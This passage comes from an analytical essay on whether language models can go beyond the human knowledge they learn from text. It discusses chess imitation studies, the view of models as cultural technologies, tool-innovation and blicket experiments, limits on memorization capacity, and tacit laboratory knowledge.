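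Developers could also regularly update the model's weights by training it on its own best work. Byrnes expects the model's mistakes to build up if they do. One reader, who had long agreed with him that learning within the context window would not be enough, now leans towards disagreeing with him about weight updates, partly because the old view had led to bad predictions. That reader expects small changes to current methods to be enough.

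If Byrnes is right about language models, the faster growth would have to come from a different kind of AI. He expects somebody to invent one, because human brains prove that it is possible. His estimates of how fast this would happen don't come from calculations. In 2025 he guessed that the change would be more gradual than a single training run but might take only a couple of years. In 2026 he suggested that getting from an obscure new method to an AI far beyond human ability would take a year or two, or even less.

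### A threshold in understanding

One commenter under Pope's essay accepts that culture explains the human jump but doubts that AI has already gained everything it can from culture. The scientific revolution also stands out in human history, and it came long after culture began. People can follow a tradition for preparing food safely without knowing why it works, but science requires at least some people to understand deeply what they are doing. The commenter suspects that there is a level of understanding past which everything on the internet becomes much more useful. A model that reached it would benefit all at once, because it has already read most of the material.

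The commenter illustrates this with two children in the same class. One is slightly more curious and a slightly better judge of what to read, and at first scores 5 percentage points higher on a test. But that student then chooses better books and gets more out of each one, so by the end of university the gap between them is large. In a second example, the commenter imagines copying their own mind at age 12 and giving the copies 1,000 years to read the whole internet. These copies would probably achieve little. Copies made at age 19 would probably also fail, but they would have some chance of producing something extremely valuable.

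These are intuitions, but simple arithmetic makes the general idea plausible. The commenter says that AIs must combine insights reliably enough for the results not to deteriorate. Suppose a discovery depends on 100 inferences and fails if any of them is wrong. A reasoner who gets each inference right 90 percent of the time will succeed about 3 times in 100,000. At 99 percent the success rate is 37 percent, and at 99.9 percent it is 90 percent. A steady improvement in reliability could therefore produce a fairly sudden improvement in what a model can build from what it has read. In real research a wrong inference is less likely to ruin the result, because people go back and fix their mistakes.

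Another participant in the discussion doubted that learning to reason scientifically could cause a large jump. They argued that moderately intelligent people who understand scientific reasoning already use it well, at least when their biases don't interfere. Exceptionally intelligent people easily outdo them in pure mathematics but have a smaller advantage in other areas, such as manipulating people. This is reasonable evidence about humans, but it may not apply to a model, which has read vastly more than any of them. If understanding helps more when there is more to understand, comparisons between humans will underestimate how much it helps a model.

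The same participant gave a better reason to expect a gradual change. Developers can use today's models to filter the next model's training data, or to write some of it. Each generation would then get early part of the benefit that a more capable model might get by working out which parts of its training data were good and which were subtly wrong. This would smooth out any jump that came from better data. It would do less to smooth a jump that came from connecting good sources, because removing bad data doesn't connect the sources that remain.

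### Predicting a text and writing it

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it, so a model trained to predict human writing need not be limited to the abilities of the people who wrote it. Suppose a web page lists numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The writer can choose 101 and 103, multiply them and write down 10,403. A model is given 10,403 first and has to find the factors to predict what comes next. With primes of a few hundred digits, the multiplication is still easy, but no known method on ordinary computers can recover the factors in a reasonable time.

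Ordinary text poses the same problem in milder forms. The results section of a paper reports an experimental outcome that the scientists themselves may not have been able to predict. An author may spend hours on a paragraph that the model has to predict as it goes along. To predict which mistake a particular person will make, a model needs to know a good deal about that person and perhaps also the right answer. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who can reproduce all of an error-prone character's mistakes without being equally error-prone herself.

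Some readers thought Yudkowsky claimed too much when he wrote that the training task is harder than being a human. One critic pointed out that a task's difficulty depends on how well it must be done. Predicting the internet almost perfectly is certainly harder than getting through an ordinary human life, but predicting it moderately well may not be. Another reader took Yudkowsky to mean only that the training task leaves room for improvement beyond the human level, as playing chess and calculating the digits of pi also do, and Yudkowsky confirmed this reading. That claim correctly rebuts the view that human text by its nature imposes a ceiling, but it doesn't show whether training will actually get a model past the human level.

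Chess provides a direct test of the actress comparison. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a model that predicts the move a human player of a given rating would make. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a serious mistake at its lowest rating setting and the best move at higher ones. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the model's internal state. The classifiers were correct about 96 percent of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating setting. So the model still represented the threat when it predicted that a weak player would miss it.

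Jiao and colleagues next retrained only Maia-2's final layer, which turns the internal state into a move. In the lowest rating band, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4 percent to 82.8 percent on positions not used in the retraining. This is good evidence that a model imitating weak players can hold more knowledge than its moves show. But Maia-2 had also trained on strong players' games, and the retraining used best moves that it could already predict at its highest setting, so the hidden knowledge could have come from those players. To find out whether a model can surpass everyone it learned from, researchers have to keep strong players out of the training data.

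### A model that beat the players it learned from

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) started with about a billion games from Lichess, a free chess website, and trained separate models on games by players rated no higher than 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. The training data recorded each game as a line of text with the moves and the result. It did not include the rules, the players' ratings or a picture of the board. The researchers then rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty.

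The models limited to 1,000 and 1,300 both reached a rating of around 1,500. On the usual scale, a player with a 200-point rating advantage has an expected score of about 75%, so even the model limited to 1,300 was clearly better than the best players in its data. The model limited to 1,500 did not surpass its limit.

The two successes depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly a model favors the moves it predicts are most likely. At a temperature of 1, it picks each move as often as its predicted probability indicates. A perfect predictor would then play like a random mixture of the players in its data, and a mixture can't do better on average than its best member. At temperatures near zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely move. Suppose that in some position each player picks the best move 40 percent of the time and each of six bad moves 10 percent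 of the time. At a temperature of 1, the model picks a bad move 60 percent of the time, as the players do. At 0.5 it does so about 27 percent of the time, and near zero it almost never does.

Lowering the temperature in effect makes the model take a majority vote of the players. Most of the benefit came from a few positions where avoiding a blunder mattered a great deal. But voting works only if the players make different mistakes. If 45 percent of them make the same mistake and 40 percent find the best move, a lower temperature makes the model repeat the mistake every time.

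Zhang and colleagues think this is why the third model failed. They found that in positions that occurred often in the data, the players' choices varied less as the rating limit rose. A player rated 1,000 may be something like a 1,500 player who makes extra random mistakes, but random mistakes don't explain the difference between a 1,500 player and a 2,000 player. The explanation is sensible, but three models are too few to rule out others, such as that the model might have been too small to play any better.

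Later work makes that alternative less likely. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) took the same three models and a fourth of the same size whose training data had no rating limit, then trained copies of each on the games of individual grandmasters. The copies played better when the original model's limit had been higher, and those from the unlimited model were clearly the best. A model of this size can therefore play better if it is trained on better games. The comparison is indirect because of the extra training, but it suggests that voting can't replace good sources.

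The voting result also supports less than the title *Transcendence* suggests. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the result offers no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't. Every move that improved their models was one that weak players already made fairly often. In terms of the four-step argument, the models used inherited knowledge better than the people who supplied it. This is valuable in fields where experts make many unrelated mistakes, but it will help least where experts share a misconception.

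Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, looked for other ways a model can surpass its sources. They invented a world of people and places, created simulated experts who each knew part of it, and trained a small language model on what the experts wrote. When 100 experts each had 20 percent of the facts right but made independent errors, the model answered more than 80 percent of the questions correctly. When most of the experts shared the same errors, which voting can't fix, the model could still beat every expert, but only if the experts wrote mostly about the subjects they knew.

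They also considered questions that no single expert could answer. One expert might know that a composer was born in a certain town, while another knows which river runs through that town. Neither knows which river runs through the composer's birthplace, but a model that has learned from both may work it out. If nobody had made the connection before, this would count as extension, though a very small one. Anyone who had read both experts could have made the same inference, but a language model has learned from far more pairs of experts than any person could read.

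## The view that language models pass knowledge on but do not create it

A model that works out which river runs through a composer's birthplace has added very little to what its sources contain. Some researchers think asking what the model has added is a mistake, like asking what a library has discovered. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that language models belong with writing, print and libraries, which let people use what others have found out. Henry Farrell is a political scientist, Alison Gopnik a psychologist who studies how children learn, Cosma Shalizi a statistician and James Evans a sociologist.

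### A technology like print or a library

A cultural technology, in this sense, changes how knowledge passes from one person to another, as the printing press did. Steam engines don't qualify, although they changed culture in other ways. Farrell and colleagues also compare models with social technologies such as markets, which condense what many people know into something simple enough to act on. When a copper mine floods, the price of copper rises, and a factory owner who has never heard of the mine uses less copper. The price leaves out nearly everything about the mine, and a language model likewise loses much of the detail in the enormous body of text it condenses. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants.

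People and other animals act on a changing world, notice what happens and revise their beliefs. Farrell and colleagues conclude that a language model, which learns to predict text, has no conception of truth or falsity. They see no reason in principle why a machine couldn't do what brains do, but they don't expect more data and computing power to turn a language model into such a machine.

Shalizi (2025) is blunter in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*. He calls language models "a new form of information retrieval" and compares the fear that they will grow into an uncontrollable intelligence to having nightmares about a card catalog running wild. He borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to one person and dies with that person unless it leaves some record, and intellect, which is the shared store of what intelligence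 has produced. For example, inventing the alphabet took intelligence, but millions of people who could never have invented it have learned it easily. Shalizi thinks models give people access to intellect but do not supply new intelligence.

Much of this shared store consists of formulas. Scientific papers in a field, for example, have the same parts in the same order, so a reader can quickly find which chemicals the experimenters used. According to Shalizi, models have learned nearly all such formulas, including many that experienced writers follow but cannot state.

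Retrieval here can include producing new text. In his talk slides *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2026) accepts that models produce text they could never have memorized. He also notes that researchers with enough access can estimate how much each training document influenced a particular response. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a physicist's textbooks also influence her best paper, and she would still have made the discovery even if we could measure that influence exactly. Showing that models only pass knowledge on would require a task that can't be solved by passing it on.

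### Drawing a circle with a teapot

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, distinguish imitation from truth-seeking. Imitation passes on a belief or skill whether or not it fits the world. Truth-seeking means checking ideas against the world and changing them when they fail. Children will copy every step of a demonstration, including steps that plainly do nothing, but they also run small experiments of their own. A cultural ratchet, in which each generation builds on what earlier ones learned, needs both abilities, and Yiu and colleagues think a language model can only imitate.

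Yiu and colleagues accept that imitation can produce something new. For example, a person who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a taller ladder will reach a higher one. They call this interpolation, since it stays within what is already known. They reserve the term "innovation" for larger steps, such as using a familiar object for a purpose that nobody has shown you.

Their main experiment tried to separate the two. Suppose you have to draw a circle without a compass and can choose a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom or a stove. People associate the ruler with a compass, but only the teapot works, because you can trace around it. The researchers gave problems like this to 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models. They also asked which object went best with the usual tool, to which the right answer was the ruler. The children saw animations,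 while the models got text. Each model answered every problem six times, once for each order of the three options, because the order affected its answers.

| | Chose the object that goes with the usual tool | Chose the object that would do the job |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude (2023) | 69.9% | 58.2% |
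| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Random guessing would give about 33 percent. The oldest OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, scored far below that on the second question, which suggests that it favored the associated object, as a system that had learned only which words occur together would. GPT-4 fits this account less well. It scored 9 points below the children, but chance could explain that gap given the published margins of error, and only its 20-point gap from the adults is clearly real.

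Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik's *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), the preprint of the same article, came out in May without results for GPT-4. It described the models as "much less capable" than people at finding a substitute tool. The version published that October added results for GPT-4 and dropped the word "much".

The gap narrowed further in a later test by Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, *Exploring Causal and Compositional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). They wrote 20 new problems and made them harder by offering two associated objects instead of one. The 100 adults they tested chose correctly 85.8 percent of the time, compared with 38.7 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 74.5 percent for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. When they told GPT-4o to assess each option separately before choosing, its score rose to 85.0 percent, almost the same as the adults'.

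The written assessments help explain the difference between the two models. In one problem, the right choice for carrying water without a glass was a swimming cap. GPT-3.5 Turbo rejected the cap because swimming caps keep water out. GPT-4o wrote that a waterproof cap turned upside down would hold water in. It also wrote that the strands of a wig could work like the bristles of a broom. Gjerde and colleagues admit they can't be sure such uses never appeared in the training text. Choosing from a list is also much easier than thinking of a swimming cap unprompted. Still, the original experiment is no longer evidence that language models can only choose conventional tools like the ruler, and GPT-4o is itself now an old model.

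Yiu and colleagues reported a second kind of test, in which knowledge of familiar objects was no help. They used a virtual machine that lights up when certain blocks, called blickets, are placed on it, sometimes singly and sometimes in combination. Four-year-olds who played freely with the machine worked out which blocks were blickets. The researchers then described what the children had done and seen to several language models, including ChatGPT, and the models failed to infer the rule. This test is closer to real discovery than the teapot problem, though the models did not choose the experiments. It is also hard to keep such a test new, and some models cited the group's earlier papers on blickets as the source of their answers.

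### Who gets the inheritance

The four-step argument treats the model as a designer who starts level with human designers. Farrell and colleagues would reject that comparison, because they see the model as a way of reaching the stock of knowledge and the person using it as the designer. An engineer who asks a model how others have stopped footbridges from swaying inherits the answer herself, as she would from a library, but sooner. On this view, the model speeds up human design and is not a separate designer that could overtake it.

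The speed-up could be large. Farrell and colleagues think we should expect larger effects from models if we see them as cultural technologies, because print and bureaucracy helped to transform societies. They note that modern science developed alongside new ways of sharing knowledge, such as journals, fast mail and coffee houses. Yudkowsky's point about the gains from the printing press supports their view.

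If only transmission improves, however, the speedup is limited. Suppose engineers spend 60 percent of a project finding out what others already know and 40 percent devising and testing something new. A perfect, instant library would let them finish 2.5 times as fast. If finding out took 90 percent of the time, they would finish ten times as fast. No library could speed them up further, because devising and testing would take as long as before.

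In *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, a post in his newsletter Programmable Mutter, Farrell explains why he expects that work to stay with people. Models don't update themselves through contact with physical reality, so they can't easily learn by experiment, which he regards as the most important source of useful innovation. He grants that models improved on various measures in the five months after the *Science* article, but he still expects their usefulness to depend on human culture.

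The *Science* article allows for one way that models might contribute to new knowledge. Farrell and colleagues think models might reveal patterns across human knowledge that no individual could see, and so connect unrelated fields. They present this as something people could do with models. But if the connections are already in the text, one can reasonably ask why a model trained on it doesn't simply output them.

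### Why models had not connected known facts

*Dwarkesh's Question*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a question the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei in 2023. Patel said that models had memorized practically everything people had written, yet hadn't made a single discovery by connecting two facts. He added that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two things caused the same symptom, and would see a possible cure.

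One well-known case of the kind Patel had in mind dates from 1986, when Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, compared two sets of medical papers. One set dealt with Raynaud's disease, in which small blood vessels narrow sharply in the cold and the fingers turn white and painful. It reported that patients tended to have thicker blood and stickier platelets, the cell fragments that form clots. The other set reported that fish oil made blood thinner, platelets less sticky, and blood vessels less likely to constrict. The researchers in one field did not cite those in the other. Swanson, who had no laboratory, combined the findings and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease. A small controlled trial in 1989 found that it delayed attacks in patients who had the disease on its own, but not in those whose symptoms came from another illness.

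Swanson called such findings undiscovered public knowledge. Every fact he needed was in print, but no one had read both sets of papers with the right question in mind. He found a similar set of links between magnesium and migraine two years later. Two cases don't show how many more there are, but a million separate findings make about 500 billion pairs in which to look.

Amodei's answer to Patel was mainly scale. He thought the models of 2023 were not yet skilled enough to combine what they knew, and he expected larger ones to do better. This doesn't explain why models are so much better at remembering things than at connecting them, but it is a prediction that could be proved wrong. Companies have since claimed that their models made a number of discoveries. Even if these claims hold up, they would not be clear evidence for scale, because the newer models were also trained differently.

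Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thinks the problem lies in what developers reward. In *The Einstein AI model*, he describes himself as a straight-A student who became a mediocre researcher because he was good at finding the answers teachers wanted and bad at doubting what he had learned. He thinks language models have the same weakness. They fill the gaps between things people already know, which he calls "manifold filling". Copernicus, by contrast, proposed that the Earth goes around the Sun when nearly everything he could have read put the Earth at the center.

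Wolf applies this even to the most famous surprise by a game-playing program, the 37th move of a 2016 game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. He considers the move a brilliant answer to a question already set by the rules of Go, and thinks a breakthrough would have been to invent Go itself.

This may well explain why models haven't produced a new theory of relativity, but it is a poor answer to Patel. Swanson filled a gap between things people already knew, which Wolf says models are good at, and he did not have to doubt anything in either set of papers to do it. If models were good at this across all of medicine, we should have seen many findings like Swanson's long before any discovery like Copernicus's.

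In *LLM Daydreaming*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen, who publishes as Gwern, offers an explanation that does cover Swanson's case. Gwern observes that a model computes only when someone gives it a task, while people go on thinking when they have nothing to do and sometimes have an idea about one subject while busy with another. A model also can't learn from its own thoughts, much like a person with severe amnesia, and Gwern knows of no such person who made a major discovery. Only a user who already suspected a connection between fish oil and Raynaud's disease would think to ask a model about it. The economist Alex Tabarrok, who wrote the Marginal Revolution post, made much the same point in 2023 when he joked that models had already found such connections and we just hadn't asked, though he now finds this less clear.

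Gwern proposes a remedy he calls a daydreaming loop. A program picks two stored facts at random and asks a model to look for a connection between them that isn't obvious. A second model scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The program stores the good ideas so that later rounds can combine them with other facts. Gwern guesses that this might cost up to 20 times as much as ordinary use, which few customers would pay for an occasional insight. He thinks AI companies might pay it themselves, because the results could help train their next models.

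The critic is likely to be the hard part. A million findings form about 500 billion pairs. Suppose one pair in a billion is worth having, which makes about 500 good connections. If the critic wrongly approves just one worthless pair in a million, it will approve about 500,000 of them. Only about one in a thousand of the approved ideas would be good, and someone would have to test them all to find out which. Even Swanson's idea, which a careful reader had picked out by hand, needed a trial with patients. Gwern's loop might therefore produce plausible guesses much faster than anyone could check them, unless it was limited to fields where checking is easy.

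### Learning from something other than people

The cultural-technology view took shape mostly before developers began to train language models heavily by trial and error. Shalizi's argument starts from the fact that training makes a model reproduce the patterns in its training text, which is a fair description of pretraining. But developers now also train a model on whichever of its own attempts a verifier accepts. If the verifier is a test suite that runs the model's code, success depends on whether the program works, even if no person has written one like it. Yiu and colleagues distinguish truth-seeking from imitation, and this kind of training looks more like truth-seeking.

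Yiu and colleagues partly foresaw the objection. They accepted that systems trained by trial and error come closer to truth-seeking, and they tried two such programs on the blicket machine. Both did badly, despite having trained on every kind of rule the machine could follow. But neither had been trained on text, so their failure is weak evidence about a model that combines trial and error with what it has learned from text. Yiu and colleagues also suggested that training on people's ratings of a model's answers may be another way of transmitting culture. That seems right, because ratings carry human judgments, but the argument doesn't extend easily to training on whether a program runs or crashes.

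Farrell and colleagues had seen early versions of the newer models when they wrote in 2025. They replied that even models that reason at length before answering usually start from a conversation with a person, and that they depend on tens of thousands of paid raters. Neither point shows that these models can't create knowledge, since a chemist whose employer tells her what to work on can still discover something that her employer didn't know.

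Shalizi concedes more in a footnote to his 2025 essay, where he writes that developers could deliberately train a model to depart from the patterns of its source text, and that the possibilities are huge. His example is a hobbyist's image generator that draws an invented world and now learns almost entirely from its own earlier pictures. He was thinking of art, where nothing outside the pictures can prove them wrong. A model that learns from its own programs also departs from its sources, but a computer has checked that those programs work.

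*AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi's May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, keeps to the original position. It describes language models as simplified summaries of text, with some further processing to make them sound natural and handle more complex tasks. It sets aside other kinds of AI, such as systems that predict protein shapes. Treating the later training as minor is reasonable if the model learns little from it that wasn't already in the text. In programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, a model could learn a good deal from this training. But it can't learn from a test suite whether a swimming cap will hold water, so for that it still relies on what people have recorded.

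## How much human knowledge a model takes in from text

The second step of the argument is that pretraining gives a language model the knowledge that human designers build on. That would be false if the model kept little of what it read, or if much of what designers know is unwritten. Researchers have measured fairly well how much models keep. They know far less about the unwritten knowledge, which probably matters more to an engineer.

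### How facts get into the weights

A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, also called parameters, rather than in a list of facts that anyone could read. In the usual design, each layer contains a block of units that works somewhat like a lookup table. Each unit responds to a certain pattern in the text so far and makes particular next words more likely. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", for instance, some units respond to the mention of the tower and make "Paris" more likely. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, Pine AI, 2026) summarizes earlier work that traced individual facts to units of this kind and edited them.

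Training builds these associations in tiny steps, so repetition matters a lot. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that larger models reproduce more of their training text word for word, and that models are more likely to reproduce a passage this way if it occurs many times in the data.

Measuring how much a model can store requires text with a known amount of information. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) made up people with random birth dates, birth cities, universities, majors and employers. They measured information in bits, where one bit settles one yes-or-no question. Picking one of 300 universities takes about 8 bits, and all the random details of one person, not counting the name, take about 47. They trained models of many sizes on short biographies containing these details, then calculated the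 least information each model must have stored to predict the details as well as it did. Well-trained models stored about 2 bits per parameter, almost regardless of size or design.

That figure applies to facts that appeared about 1,000 times in training. For facts that appeared 100 times, it fell to about 1 bit. When the researchers mixed in seven tokens of junk for every useful one, a model trained on each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much as it did without the junk. When they also put a special marker in front of the useful passages, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia page, the model stored about half as much as it did without the junk.

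In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings of tokens, which have no meaning, so a model can predict the next token only if it has seen that string before. They then calculated how many fewer bits it takes to describe the strings with the trained model than without it. The saving leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, even as they added more strings.

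These results are compatible because the researchers counted different things. Morris and colleagues counted everything a model retained about an exact sequence, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts, not the model's memory of which sentence had stated them. Models trained in this way can also use the facts to answer questions about the people after some further training. The 2-bit figure is therefore closer to what a designer would call knowledge, and the 3.6-bit figure is closer to the limit on storage of any kind.

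### What fits into a trillion parameters

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, about as many as some of the largest models whose makers disclose the number. It could store 250 gigabytes at 2 bits per parameter, or 450 gigabytes at 3.6 bits. The text it learns from is far larger. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives an average of 3.94 characters per token for English. At one byte per character, that makes about 59 terabytes.

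| Parameters | Capacity at 2 bits each | Capacity at 3.6 bits each | Share of 59 terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (smallest Llama 3) | 2 GB | 3.6 GB | under 0.01% |
| 405 billion (largest Llama 3) | 101 GB | 182 GB | 0.2–0.3% |
| 1 trillion | 250 GB | 450 GB | 0.4–0.8% |

The last column exaggerates the loss, because English is very predictable. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that a letter of English carries only about one bit of information for a reader who knows what came before it, an eighth of the byte that a computer uses. On that estimate the 59 terabytes contain about 7 terabytes of information, and a trillion-parameter model could hold 3 to 6 percent of it. (Morris and colleagues also put 15 trillion tokens at about 7 terabytes. They call this the size on disk, which seems too small for uncompressed text.)

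A model doesn't need all of that information either. Much of it concerns exact wording, and web pages often repeat the same facts. Allen-Zhu and Li guess that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks, about 20 billion words together, contain fewer than 14 billion bits of factual knowledge. At their rate, a trillion-parameter model could hold more than 140 times that much. Their guess is less than one bit per word, which may be too low, but the model could still hold all of this knowledge if the true figure were 100 times higher.

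Models also replace examples with rules. Morris and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary text memorizes particular passages until its capacity is full. When trained on more text, it retains less about each passage and relies more on patterns that hold across many. A model that has learned to multiply, for example, doesn't need to store every product it has read. Rules are also more useful to a designer, who can do more with the formula for how a beam bends than with ten thousand records of bent beams.

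The figures for a trillion parameters are extrapolations, since the largest model Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion. A working model also needs some of its parameters for grammar and reasoning. Even so, the arithmetic suggests that a model will keep the regularities and often-repeated facts and lose much of what only a few pages mention.

### Facts that few people wrote about

Bojie Li used 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity to test how much knowledge models take in from text. Some ask what year a minor institution was founded, and others ask for a named computer scientist's field and one piece of their work. Among 93 models of known size, scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters.

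Li compared 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found that newer models did not do detectably better than older ones of the same size. On reasoning tests, by contrast, developers have been getting the same performance out of ever smaller models. Li's explanation is that a model can learn a more compact method of reasoning, but nobody can work out a founding year from general principles, so the model has to store it.

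The best models answered about 22 to 28 percent of the most obscure questions correctly. This score is a poor measure of how much rare knowledge models lose, because Li sorted the questions by which models could answer them, and the most obscure level consists of those that a leading model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got wrong. According to Li, models also tend to recognize researchers whose work had wide influence, but often don't know those with just as many citations spread over many small contributions. That loss would matter to an engineer, because much practical knowledge is in minor papers, such as those reporting that a particular alloy cracked.

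*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a broader test, originally with 6,000 questions on business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences. Models must answer without searching for anything. One question, reproduced in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), asks in what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 percent, on the October 2026 version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. This shows that the best models still have many gaps. It isn't an estimate of how much professional knowledge the model has, because the makers chose hard questions and had just removed the ones that had become too easy.

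A model can answer a question wrongly even when it has stored the fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the passage leading up to each fact, typically about 100 words. If the model could then supply the fact, they counted it as stored. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. But when the researchers asked about the same facts without the passage, these models failed on roughly a quarter to a third. Letting the models reason before answering reduced the failures to 11 or 12 percent.

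The standard was strict, since a model had to answer four versions of the question, two of which gave the answer and asked for the subject. Still, obscurity reduced recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 percent of the facts from the most-read fifth of the pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least-read fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it could recall 84.6 percent of those from the most-read pages and 63.3 percent of those from the least-read.

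Calderon and colleagues therefore attribute most errors of leading models to a failure to recall facts the models have stored. This is convincing for facts from Wikipedia, and it contradicts the simple view that a model is too small to store what is in the text it was trained on. But developers probably take more care to include Wikipedia than almost any other source, and many other sites repeat its content, so a fact that appears on only one obscure web page may never have been stored.

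In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) searched web pages that a standard quality filter would have removed from the training data, and wrote 1,094 questions on which such pages disagree. For example, some sources say Mother Teresa was born on August 26, 1910, and others say August 27. The three strongest models gave at least one of the recorded answers on about 97 percent or more of the questions, but even the best gave both on only 52.4 percent. A model with 2 billion parameters gave no correct answer on 81 percent.

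Pan and colleagues kept a question only if authoritative sources such as Wikipedia supported both answers, so these facts are less obscure than the discarded pages suggest. The models were better at giving both answers when more pages supported the less common one. Losing the less common answer would do harm in a field where the minority is right, though it does none when that answer is a wrong birthday.

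Losses of this kind matter less if the model can look things up, as engineers do with steel tables. Mallen and colleagues, whose 2023 study Li cites, found that models given relevant documents could correctly answer questions about little-known facts they couldn't recall. A model with a search tool can therefore make up for much of what its weights lack, but only if someone has published the information.

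### What nobody wrote down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognize a friend's face among thousands but can't explain how. Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that its holders have not put into words, or cannot. He thought science depended on it as much as everyday life did.

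In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied several British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser, first built in Canada. Published papers described the design, but none of the laboratories he studied got a laser to work from written sources alone. The ones that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a group that already had a working laser, though even that did not guarantee success. Talking to a well-informed person who had never built one was not enough.

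Some of what the builders didn't know was easy to explain once somebody noticed it. One electrical lead had to be short, but early builders didn't know this was important and so had no reason to mention it. Such knowledge can be published later, and a future model may learn it. The feel of a correctly tightened joint is much harder to write down. A commenter at the newsletter Understanding AI says that replicating an experiment still often means flying someone in from the original laboratory to show "where they had to kick the machine". This is only an anecdote, but it agrees with what Collins saw fifty years earlier.

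Text carries some tacit knowledge. Shalizi pointed out that models have learned formulas that experienced writers follow but cannot state. Writers produce text, so a model can learn these formulas from their work without any explanation. Programmers' habits are likewise visible in their code. But a glassblower's skill leaves almost no trace in the text that language models are trained on. If this is right, step 2 is close to true for software design and much less so for laboratory work.

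Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how far a model can help with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The five tasks modeled the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers stated the goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

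The main measure was how many people finished the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with a model finished them (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6 percent). That one-person difference could easily be chance.

The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with a model and 19 percent without. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that a model makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. People with a model also tended to get further through each procedure. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of people with a model succeeded, compared with 55.3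 percent of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner.

The trial's results are less clear about tacit knowledge. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone may teach sterile technique, or how healthy cells look, better than text does. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which supports this. But growing cells was expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, and it was by far the easiest of the three central tasks. In the DNA task, the models often recommended wrong sequences and wrong materials. People can and do write this kind of information down, so newer models may well make fewer of these mistakes.

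The trial also had no group with an experienced teacher, which would have shown how much text and video leave out. Without one, we can't tell whether participants failed because they lacked know-how or had too little time. They may also not have known what to ask, and a trained biologist might have got far more from the same models. Still, more than nine in ten people in both groups failed to finish, despite having eight weeks, unlimited attempts and a large part of the written record on their screens. This is consistent with Collins's work and with what happened to Burke and Wills's expedition.

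### More fields than one person can learn

A model can also take in far more than a person can. In a 2009 paper, the economist Benjamin Jones described the "burden of knowledge", which grows as knowledge accumulates and each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People respond by studying longer or specializing more narrowly, and narrow specialists have to work in larger teams. Jones found signs of this in US patent records, where inventors were becoming older at their first patent, changing fields less often and sharing patents with more colleagues. This burden is one proposed reason for falling research productivity.

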